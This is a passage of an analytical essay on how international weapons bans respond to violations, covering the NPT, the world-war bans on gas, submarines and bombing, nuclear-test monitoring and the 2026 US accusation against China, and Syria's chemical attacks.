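Sociologists have long argued that punishing a rule-breaker may make a group's rule clearer and stronger. *NPT as an antifragile system* (Smetana and O'Mahoney, 2021) applies this argument to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which every member except five recognised nuclear powers renounces nuclear weapons. The word "antifragile" comes from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for things that improve under stress, as muscles do.

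Smetana and O'Mahoney argue that a breach can help a treaty in four ways. Members condemn the breach together, which reaffirms the rule. They also draw a sharper line between themselves and outsiders, settle what the rule means in practice, and have an opportunity to create new rules and institutions. Smetana and O'Mahoney count the result as an improvement if the treaty gains members or adds rules that serve its original purpose, and as damage if it loses members or lowers its aims.

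Their first case is India's underground nuclear explosion of 18 May 1974. India called it peaceful and had never joined the treaty, but many governments thought it had violated the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. The immediate reaction was muddled. The head of France's atomic energy commission sent a telegram of congratulation, which France later withdrew, and the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, told his department not to issue a strong statement. Canada took the explosion more seriously because the plutonium had come from a research reactor it had helped build. Canada cut off nuclear assistance at once and did not resume cooperation until 2010.

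The larger changes took several years. Exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on nuclear sales. France and West Germany stopped exporting plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. Canada and the United States used their exports to pressure countries that had signed the treaty without ratifying it. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975, and Japan in 1976.

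The second case is Iraq, which had been working secretly on a bomb while a member of the treaty. Inspectors discovered this in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. One team chased trucks leaving a site, came under fire, and identified the cargo as equipment for enriching uranium. Until then, the International Atomic Energy Agency had in practice inspected only the nuclear material that governments declared. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gave inspectors much more information and access to undeclared sites. By the end of 2020, 136 states had such an agreement in force.

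These are real improvements, but the choice of cases favors the theory. Smetana and O'Mahoney chose episodes old enough for the whole response to have played out, so they left out Iran, as well as North Korea, the only country ever to leave the treaty. That makes sense for tracing how a treaty adapts, but it means that both examples come from a treaty already known to have survived, with no failed rule for comparison.

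The violations may have been less useful than they look in hindsight. Nuclear exporters had been discussing controls since 1970, so some of the tightening might have happened without India's test. The end of the Cold War contributed a lot to the treaty's growth in the 1990s. Iraq's defeat in the war over Kuwait led to the discovery of its programme. Smetana and O'Mahoney claim only that the treaty improved after these shocks, not that it would have struggled without them.

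They also limit the argument to cases where violations are infrequent and members are able and willing to condemn them. Neither India nor Iraq was a core supporter of the treaty, and a breach by one of the five recognised nuclear powers might do far more damage.

India is also an awkward success because the rule became less strict for India, the original offender, while becoming stricter for nearly everyone else. India kept its weapons programme, tested again in 1998, and later obtained a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

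The two cases support the narrower claim that a violation can show exactly where a rule is weak. The parties may then agree to repairs they had previously thought unnecessary or too expensive. A timid first response does not rule out these repairs, but in both cases somebody had to draft the new rule and use exports, money or inspections to get others to accept it.

### Gas, submarines and bombing in the world wars

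The world wars provide the missing comparison, because states under extreme pressure abandoned some restraints and kept another.

Before 1914, European states had agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. Germany fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops in October 1914, and 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian troops the following January. Neither attack had any effect, and restraint continued. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops instead opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the opposing trenches. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. A few months later Britain released chlorine in the same way, and soon both sides were ignoring the ban and firing gas shells.

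All three routes are visible here. Britain retaliated, each side copied the other's methods, and expectations of compliance had been low from the start. France had used tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and Germany feared that the French would be the first to use something worse. Mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to that fear. The possible gain also looked enormous, since both sides were desperate to break the stalemate and nobody yet knew that gas would not break it.

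The rule for submarines failed for a different reason. It allowed a warship to sink an enemy merchant ship only after giving a warning and providing for the crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shoot, and it had no room for survivors. German submarines mostly followed the rule at first. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed a compromise, which Germany accepted and Britain rejected.

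Punishment had some effect, but it did not save a rule that submarines could hardly follow. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing more than 1,000 people, American protests helped bring about new orders to spare passenger ships. But in January 1917 Germany gambled on winning the war through unrestricted submarine warfare, and in April the United States declared war on Germany. Few violators have been punished more severely. States restated the rule in 1930 and 1936 without making it any more practical for submarines to follow. Germany ordered its submarines to obey the rule at the start of the next war, then relaxed the order within weeks. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

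The bombing of cities in the Second World War shows how an exaggerated report and an accident can help end restraint. In the First World War, both sides had bombed cities despite rules agreed at The Hague, and German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain. Britain and Germany still tried to avoid bombing each other's civilians in 1939 and early 1940, and Hitler allowed no reprisal attacks on cities without his approval. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead, and Britain began bombing industrial targets in Germany. Its bombers were so inaccurate that they also hit the surrounding cities. On 24 August, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and both sides stopped trying to spare civilians.

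Gas is the exception. All the major powers had large stocks in 1939, and Britain and Germany were soon killing each other's civilians with explosives, yet neither used gas against the other. German forces murdered people with gas in the Holocaust, so Germany's restraint toward Britain did not come from a general moral refusal to use it.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the contrast mainly by the weapon's limited usefulness and the clarity of the rule. By 1939 armies had masks and knew that gas was unlikely to decide a battle, so using it would mainly bring retaliation in kind. The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier pointed out that "no gas" is an unusually easy line for enemies to agree on without talking, whereas "some gas" raises questions about where and how much. Bombing was legal only against certain targets, which pilots could not reliably hit. Leaders could also keep gas in depots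 under central control, which made an accident like the one over London less likely.

Accidents and unauthorised acts were still possible. German and Polish troops used gas in isolated incidents in Poland in 1939, but these did not lead to escalation. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), a study of British and German restraint, argues that the culture of each military service did much to decide which limits held. The Royal Air Force had organised itself around long-range bombing, and the German navy valued submarines for attacking merchant shipping, but neither country's army had much enthusiasm for gas. A service that wants to use a weapon is more likely to treat an ambiguous incident as permission. One sign of danger after a breach is therefore a military organisation, on any side, that already has plans to use the forbidden weapon and is asking to carry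 them out.

### How often bans have held

Four famous cases cannot show how common either outcome is. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow scored how well each side in the interstate wars of the twentieth century followed the laws of war on subjects such as chemical weapons, bombing, prisoners and the treatment of civilians. The two sides' compliance tended to be similar, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Reciprocity was weaker where individual soldiers could break the rules on their own, as with prisoners, than where commanders controlled the weapon.

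This fits the game-theory account, including its point about imperfect monitoring, because retaliating sensibly is harder when nobody knows whether a killing reflected policy or indiscipline. The pattern does not prove retaliation, since a brutal war can lower standards on both sides at once. Morrow's result on ratification also qualifies Scharre and Lamberth's view that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. A treaty may help enemies recognise which conduct they are supposed to reciprocate, even if it cannot force them to comply.

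Scharre and Lamberth's catalogue covers a much longer period, from ancient Indian prohibitions on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Their verdicts on its 44 entries break down as follows:

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Successful, or generally so | 26 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived | 3 |
| Held in the Cold War, then collapsed | 3 |
| Mixed or partial success | 3 |
| Unknown | 3 |

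More than half of the bans Scharre and Lamberth list succeeded, which is more than cynics about weapons bans would usually expect. The figure should be discounted somewhat, because the entries are not independent (several concern poison or gas) and some of the successes were barely tested. The ban on weapons on the moon has held, for example, but armies have had little use for weapons there. Scharre and Lamberth also define success as restraint in behaviour, which mostly measures compliance and leaves out whether anyone still holds violators to the rule.

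The most relevant entries are the seven rated generally successful "with some exceptions", which include the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons, landmines and nuclear testing. Some of the exceptions involved states that had never joined, but others were clear violations. The Soviet Union was building up a huge secret biological weapons programme when it signed the treaty against them, and that ban is still in place. On this evidence, one violator seldom ends a widely supported ban.

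Scharre and Lamberth use two factors to explain why some bans last and others fail. The first is whether states want the ban, which depends on how horrible they find the weapon compared with how useful it is. The second is whether the ban is workable, meaning that the line is clear, states can comply and can see whether others do, and not too many of them need to agree. After a violation, it helps to ask which factor has changed. If the weapon has just proved far more useful than expected, condemnation alone is unlikely to preserve the ban.

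A ban among many states is harder to negotiate, but it can lose one of them and still have members left to defend it. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is easier when it needs fewer states, and the United States and the Soviet Union did agree in 1987 to ban a whole class of intermediate-range missiles. But when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating that treaty, there were no other major powers in it to defend the ban. Both countries suspended the treaty in early 2019, and the United States withdrew later that year.

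## Establishing that a line was crossed: nuclear testing

Somebody has to show that a violation happened before anybody can condemn or punish it. This used to be easy with nuclear tests, because most governments that exploded a bomb wanted the world to know. The responsible state was rarely in doubt either, since states usually tested on territory they controlled, whereas the chemical attacks in Syria needed a separate body to identify the attacker. A test small enough to hide is harder to establish. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting one in 2020, and by December no independent body had confirmed it or ruled it out.

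### How the monitoring system detects an explosion

The CTBTO's network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete. The stations use four methods, because a bomb might go off underground, underwater or in the air.

The 170 seismic stations record ground vibrations. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. Analysts therefore compare the two types of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also estimate the depth, because an event ten kilometres down is too deep to be a bomb. The waves' arrival times at several stations give the location. Their size gives a magnitude, from which analysts estimate the yield, the energy released in tonnes of TNT.

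Sixty infrasound stations would detect an explosion in the atmosphere by measuring the slight pressure changes caused by sound too low for people to hear. Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough for the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometres underwater.

The other 80 stations sample the air for radionuclides, the radioactive particles and gases that a nuclear explosion creates. They provide the only direct proof that an explosion was nuclear, since a large chemical explosion can produce the same seismic waves. Xenon is the most useful gas because it can seep through cracks in rock even when solid debris stays underground. But xenon-133, a common form, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, and reactors and medical isotope plants release it too.

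Computers in Vienna combine the stations' detections into a list of possible events, some of which never happened. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) describes how analysts identify these false events partly by looking for stations that should have recorded the event but didn't. The computers also miss real events. Only about 60 per cent of the events in the analysts' final bulletin start from the automatic list, according to Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026).

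### How small a test the system can detect

In October 2025, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said its monitoring system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2025). He was more careful in his statement of 6 February 2026, where he put the lower limit for detection at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb.

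The detection limit is lower at known test sites where recordings of past explosions can serve as templates for finding new ones. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate by two experts at an American weapons laboratory that templates might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less.

A state can also make a test look smaller by "decoupling" it, setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy reaches the rock. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, in which the best result on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The academy expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, so a 400-tonne explosion might look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes.

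Decoupling is risky for the cheater. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton bomb (1,000 tonnes) needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and radioactive gas may still escape through cracks. The cheater also cannot be sure in advance how well the cavity will work. Other states are trying to improve their ability to recognise the signs of a decoupled test, as Trevithick (2026) describes in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

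Tests below the limit are still useful enough that a government might want to run them. According to the same 2012 study, explosions under 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield bombs, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve warhead designs.

### Why nobody can send inspectors

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, any member could request an on-site inspection if it was unclear whether an event was a nuclear test. At least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve the request within four days. Inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, aftershocks and disturbed ground.

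None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, so for now the CTBTO can only rehearse inspections. In a November interview with Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), Floyd described an exercise then under way in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. Some played the inspectors and others the inspected state, at a site where the organisers had planted evidence.

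Signatories still have a duty not to test in the meantime. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty acknowledged in 2016 that a test would "defeat the object or purpose" of the test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). If China did test in 2020, it therefore violated that duty.

### The moratorium of 1958 and the partial ban of 1963

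The first halt to testing was informal. The United States and Britain stopped on 31 October 1958, as treaty talks opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. President Eisenhower announced that this released the United States from its pledge but that it would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too, and the moratorium survived its first breach because the other side had chosen not to resume testing in response.

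The testing moratorium lasted almost three years, but the commitments behind it were weakening. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests as part of its justification. It exploded a bomb two days later, so it had clearly been preparing for some time.

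The tests were easy to detect because the Soviet Union had announced that it would resume testing and was doing so in the atmosphere. The response had little effect. The UN General Assembly voted 87 to 11 to appeal to the Soviet Union not to explode a planned 50-megaton bomb, and the Soviet Union exploded it three days later. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, imposed no sanctions. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September 1961 and atmospheric testing the following April. In 1962 four countries conducted 178 tests, the most in any year.

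The recovery came in August 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They left out underground tests mainly because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In effect, the three governments banned only the tests they could detect from a distance, and they moved their testing underground. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

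### India and Pakistan in 1998

India announced that it had exploded three nuclear devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. American intelligence agencies had missed the preparations. Seismic stations clearly recorded the 11 May explosions, although seismologists put the yield well below India's figure. Seismologists found no sign of the 13 May explosions, which India said had a combined yield of less than a kiloton, so outsiders might never have known about them without India's announcement.

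Pakistan was clearly the country most likely to test next. President Clinton telephoned its prime minister repeatedly and offered inducements not to test, which is the kind of intervention that Granovetter's threshold model supports. Pakistan tested anyway, on 28 and 30 May.

The Security Council unanimously condemned both countries on 6 June, in Resolution 1172, and told them to stop, but it imposed no sanctions. Individual governments imposed their own penalties. American law required the United States to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, and Japan suspended new loans. The United States began easing its sanctions within months. It lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted both countries' help after the 11 September attacks.

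India and Pakistan nonetheless declared moratoriums, and neither has tested since. No third country followed them. Pakistan had been reacting to India, its rival, and no other government was in the same position.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and the monitoring system detected every explosion. Proving that the explosions were nuclear was harder. A station in Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after the first test, but the system found none after the second. After the third, the system detected xenon in Japan only after 55 days. When North Korea said that its sixth test was a hydrogen bomb, NORSAR (2017), a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, replied that seismic data alone could not show whether this was true, though a larger yield made the claim more credible.

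The Security Council responded to each test with a new round of sanctions:

| Test | Magnitude | Council's response | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Resolution 1718, after 5 days | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and on luxury imports |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | Resolution 1874, after 18 days | Ban on all arms exports |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | Resolution 2094, after 23 days | Limits on financial transfers, including cash |
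| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | Resolution 2270, after 56 days | Compulsory cargo inspections, limits on coal and iron exports |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | Resolution 2321, after 82 days | Firm cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | Resolution 2375, after 8 days | Cap on refined oil imports, ban on textile exports |

The sanctions failed to stop the programme, since North Korea tested again after each of the first five rounds. It has not tested since 2017, but it announced a halt in 2018 during talks with South Korea and the United States, and it said it had finished the testing it needed. The sanctions probably explain at most part of this pause.

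The UN sanctions on North Korea's nuclear tests may have done more to uphold the prohibition than to change North Korea's behaviour. China and Russia voted for all six resolutions, so for eleven years even North Korea's closest partners treated testing as punishable. No other country tested in response, though South Korea and Japan, which had the most reason to want a bomb, both rely on American protection. International agreement has since weakened. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

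### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to conceal its testing and had been preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the test ban. In 2019 it had said only that China had "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments.

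Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the evidence. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from the Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The known tests at Lop Nur in the 1990s were larger, with magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). According to an AP report in Newsday, Yeaw also complained that China had refused to let seismic stations operate as close to Lop Nur as others do to the American site in Nevada.

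China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. Its ambassador in Geneva said that China had never violated the treaty. The Kremlin's spokesman denied that either Russia or China had conducted any nuclear tests, according to Torre News' *US ramps up nuclear claims against China*.

The CTBTO first said, on 6 February, that its system had detected nothing consistent with a test. After Yeaw gave the time of the alleged test, Floyd (2026) announced on 17 February that the system had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so he said the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

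Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned the two events at first. The statements are compatible, because an event can be real but too small to identify. But the first statement was easy to misread. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, treated it as support for their finding that no seismic event had occurred at the site. A monitoring body that reports finding nothing should say in the same sentence how large an event it could have missed.

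NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the time of the alleged test. Liang reports that the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which is consistent with an explosion. However, earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when the data come from only one good station. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

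The American account has other difficulties. Yeaw described a single explosion, while the CTBTO found two events. Its coordinates place them about 60 kilometres apart, although locations based on so little data are rough. If the treaty were in force, a single inspection area could not include both points, because it can be no more than 50 kilometres across. When Osugi wrote in March, nobody had announced a detection of radionuclides. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one part of the test site from before and after the event and saw no significant change, but the site is large and a test in an old tunnel might leave no visible trace.

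The yield is just as uncertain. Osugi gives NORSAR's estimate as 3 to 15 tonnes. If the explosion was decoupled, meaning set off in a cavity that muffles the signal, the true yield would be higher. It would be 60 to 600 tonnes if a cavity in hard rock had reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, and could be around a kiloton if the cavity was in salt. Liang notes that China's known tests there were in granite and other rock, while Rodgers and Bermudez think the area's salt makes it suitable for decoupling. The recording is therefore consistent with a natural tremor, a tiny explosion or a militarily useful test.

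Even a confirmed chain reaction would not show that China meant to break the rule. Rodgers and Bermudez note that an American safety experiment in 1957 accidentally produced a yield of 500 tons. They add that it can be technically hard to tell where a permitted experiment ends and a self-sustaining reaction begins.

### What an alarm is worth

A signal that looks like an explosion is weaker evidence of a nuclear test than it seems, because real tests are so rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1 per cent of suspicious events are nuclear tests, and that the analysts' method raises an alarm for 80 per cent of tests and, mistakenly, for 5 per cent of other events.

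Out of 10,000 suspicious events, 100 are tests, and 80 of those set off an alarm. The other 9,900 events produce 495 false alarms. There are 575 alarms in all, so the chance that any one of them means a violation is

80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%.

The answer is sensitive to some of the assumptions and not to others:

| Assumption changed | Chance that an alarm means a test |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| The method catches every test | 17% |
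| The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% | 45% |
| A second, independent method also raises an alarm | 72% |
| Other evidence had already put the chance at 20% | 80% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases confidence that a suspected nuclear test was real, but detecting every test adds little to it. Adding a second method with the same error rates increases that confidence even more, but only if it is independent of the first, such as xenon detection rather than a new analysis of the same Kazakh recording.

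The last line of the table may explain part of the disagreement over Lop Nur. A government with secret intelligence could reasonably start from a much higher figure than outside seismologists and reach a different conclusion from the same signal. Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that the claim might rest on such intelligence, but Yeaw declined to say whether it did. Outsiders cannot give much weight to evidence they haven't seen, especially when the government holding it has an interest in testing.

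The starting figure could also be far lower than 1 per cent. Kitov reprocessed the monitoring data for 21 to 23 June 2020 in a region around Lop Nur and found 30 small events, or ten a day. Judging by their timing, most were probably mining and other industrial activity. Analysts had not checked these automatic results, but at that rate there would be about 3,650 events a year, so anyone who searches old records for events resembling explosions will find some. If one of the 3,650 was a nuclear test, an alarm with the same error rates would be right less than half a per cent of the time.

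The absence of an alarm is evidence only against tests the system could have detected. With the original figures, it lowers the probability of a test from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. For a decoupled test of a few hundred tonnes, the detection rate may be close to zero, in which case the absence of an alarm barely changes the probability.

### Accusing early or waiting

The responder has to decide how much certainty to demand before going public. Let *B* be the benefit of accusing a state that is guilty and *C* the harm of accusing one that is innocent. If *p* is the probability of guilt, an accusation is worthwhile when

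*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

An accusation is worthwhile at 14 per cent only if the benefit is more than six times the harm, but at 72 per cent it is worthwhile even if the harm is two and a half times the benefit.

One argument for speed is that evidence disappears. After two months, less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 remains. An early accusation may also deter the next test, and a government that says nothing can appear to accept what happened. But false alarms are common, and a government that has publicly accused a rival will find it embarrassing to retract the accusation. When social media users claimed that two tremors in Iran in October 2024 were secret nuclear tests, the CTBTO identified them within days as earthquakes. Floyd was still rebutting the claim in 2026, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

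The United States waited more than five years to accuse China publicly, and the delay did little to strengthen its public case. By 2026, any radioactive xenon from a test had long since decayed. The accusation also came three months after President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, which made the accusation easier for China to dismiss.

A responder can collect evidence before deciding whether to make an accusation. On the first day, it can take air samples and save recordings, privately ask the suspected state for an explanation, and give independent seismologists the exact time and place. If it later accuses the state publicly, it can say how confident it is and which alternatives it has ruled out.

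Joint measurement once helped resolve a similar argument. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, it was stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over whether the Soviets were cheating. This was hard to settle, partly because American analysts had to guess how strongly the rock at the Soviet site transmitted seismic waves. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

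### When an accusation becomes an excuse

An unproved accusation of nuclear testing can do more damage than the alleged test. On 30 October 2025, Trump said that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno cited that announcement immediately before accusing China. Yeaw later said that "equal basis" meant responding to what others had done, with China and Russia as the standard, and not returning to huge atmospheric explosions. The tests the United States allows itself would then depend on what it believes about secret Chinese and Russian tests. If it wrongly believes that they have tested, a US test in response would be the first real breach by a major power since the treaty opened for signature.

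The administration has been inconsistent about what it intends. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. But when a senator asked him to rule out an explosive test, he said the decision was the president's, according to an article republished by CNDP. At the same hearing, another senator noted that the heads of the American weapons laboratories had certified every year for 25 years that there was no technical need to test.

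Other states might well follow. After Trump's announcement, Osugi notes, Russia's defence minister proposed preparing for tests in the Arctic and said they could take place at short notice. Russia had already revoked its ratification of the treaty in 2023. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports a warning from the UN's disarmament chief that any resumption risked "triggering reciprocal tests and an arms race". The United States would probably gain least from renewed testing, since it has conducted more than 1,000 tests to China's 45 and has less to learn from another.

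If the administration insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest an agreement that allows very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under transparent monitoring. This would bring the rule closer to what the monitoring system can verify, as the partial ban did in 1963. It would also legalise what China is accused of doing, and Rodgers and Bermudez acknowledge that it might weaken the prohibition. Their proposal for reciprocal visits to the test sites is a better first step because it would leave the rule intact.

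By December 2026 the prohibition was under strain but still in place. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, said in September that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year, though it was probably still exploring the option. No state admitted to testing or claimed a right to test in secret. All three governments used the terms of the ban when they accused or threatened each other, so concordance remained fairly high. Implementation was the weakest indicator, with nine ratifications still missing.

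Diplomacy had moved further than the public argument suggested. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September Wall Street Journal report that the United States and China were holding quiet talks. In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cited a report that China had first raised the idea of reciprocal visits. The talks had covered laboratories, and the United States was also willing to discuss test sites, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

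Visits now could give both sides a record of normal activity at Lop Nur and in Nevada, which would make a false alarm less likely the next time a station in Kazakhstan records a small tremor. They probably could not settle what happened in June 2020.

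## Naming and punishing the violator: chemical weapons in Syria

In Syria, unlike at Lop Nur, there was soon little doubt that somebody had broken the ban on chemical weapons. Doctors treated thousands of victims, and laboratories found the nerve agent sarin in samples from attack sites. The arguments were about who was responsible and how to respond. They began in 2012 and continued after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In that time other states tried almost every response available, so the case is a good test of which ones work.

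### From the American warning to the disarmament deal

On 20 August 2012, President Obama said that the United States would consider it a red line if "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons were moved or used. The phrase left it unclear whether a small attack would count. The first attack substantiated in *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) took place in Homs four months later, on 23 December. The study, from a Berlin research institute, contains one of the fullest counts of chemical attacks in the war.

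More small attacks followed in the spring. In June 2013 the White House said that Assad's forces had used sarin "on a small scale" several times. The political scientist Richard Price suggested in Good Authority (2017) that Assad might have taken the weak international reaction as permission to go further.

Early on 21 August 2013, government forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The American government put the death toll at more than 1,400, and British intelligence put it at 350 or more. UN inspectors had arrived in Damascus only days earlier to investigate previous attacks.

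On 29 August the British parliament voted narrowly against taking part in a strike on Syria. Two days later Obama said the United States should strike, but that he would ask Congress first. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea. By 14 September the United States and Russia had a plan, and Syria was joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

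The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118 on 27 September. It also decided to impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again, but those measures would require a separate vote, and Russia could veto them.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the last of them out of the country in June 2014, and an American vessel neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea that summer. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants. Price argues that the deal removed far more of the arsenal than bombing would have. This is almost certainly right, because the planned strikes were limited and bombs cannot safely destroy stored nerve agent.

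In the thesis *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement*, German (2014) asked why other states enforced the ban in Syria but not after earlier chemical attacks. German credits both the convention, which supplied an inspection system and disarmament procedures, and a powerful state that could credibly threaten force and chose to hold back. Both were probably necessary. Assad had shown no interest in joining the convention before the threat of force, and without the convention nobody would have had a ready way to take his weapons.

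### Chlorine in place of sarin

The deal did more to change which chemical Assad's forces used than to stop their chemical attacks. Schneider and Lütkefend list ten sarin attacks between March and August 2013. They list only one in the more than two years after Ghouta, and give it the lowest of their three confidence grades. They also list no chemical attacks of any kind between 28 August and 23 December 2013, so the threatened strike and the deal together produced a pause of nearly four months.

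In April 2014, government helicopters began dropping containers of chlorine on villages in northern Hama, where a rebel offensive threatened the main highway between Damascus and Aleppo. Schneider and Lütkefend count at least 43 chlorine attacks there in three months. Chlorine is cheap, and it is legal to own because waterworks need it, so Syria did not have to surrender it. Using it as a weapon still breached the convention, which forbids using any toxic chemical to harm people in war.

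Chlorine is also much less deadly than sarin. Medical workers and rescuers attributed 188 deaths and more than 5,000 injuries directly to it over the whole war. By the American estimate, the attack on Ghouta killed over seven times as many people in one night. The deal therefore probably saved many lives, even though the attacks continued. But killing was only part of their purpose, because chlorine is heavier than air and sinks into the basements where families were sheltering from ordinary bombs.

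Schneider and Lütkefend found good evidence for 336 chemical attacks up to April 2018. They attribute about 98 per cent to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group. By May 2020 their count had risen to 349 out of 519 reported attacks (Lütkefend and Schneider 2020, *Methodology*). Some of the increase may reflect new evidence about earlier incidents.

About 90 per cent of the 336 attacks came after Ghouta, but that period was also seven times as long as the one before it. The monthly average rose from about four to a little over five. Some of that rise may come from better record-keeping, because local medical staff had little experience of identifying chemical attacks early in the war. The 90 per cent figure is therefore weaker evidence than is often assumed that Obama's retreat led to a surge in attacks. A fairer criticism of the deal is that it failed to reduce the number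 of attacks.

### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 4 April 2017, a Syrian aircraft dropped a sarin bomb on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Estimates of the death toll range from about 80 to over 100. Three days later, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the aircraft had used.

No confirmed sarin attack has followed, but chlorine attacks continued. In early 2018 the government set out to retake Eastern Ghouta, and local rescuers counted 19 chlorine attacks during the offensive. On 7 April a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma, the last rebel-held town in the area, killing at least 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to the chemical weapons programme.

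| Response | What followed |
|---|---|
| American warning, August 2012 | First substantiated attack after four months, Ghouta after a year |
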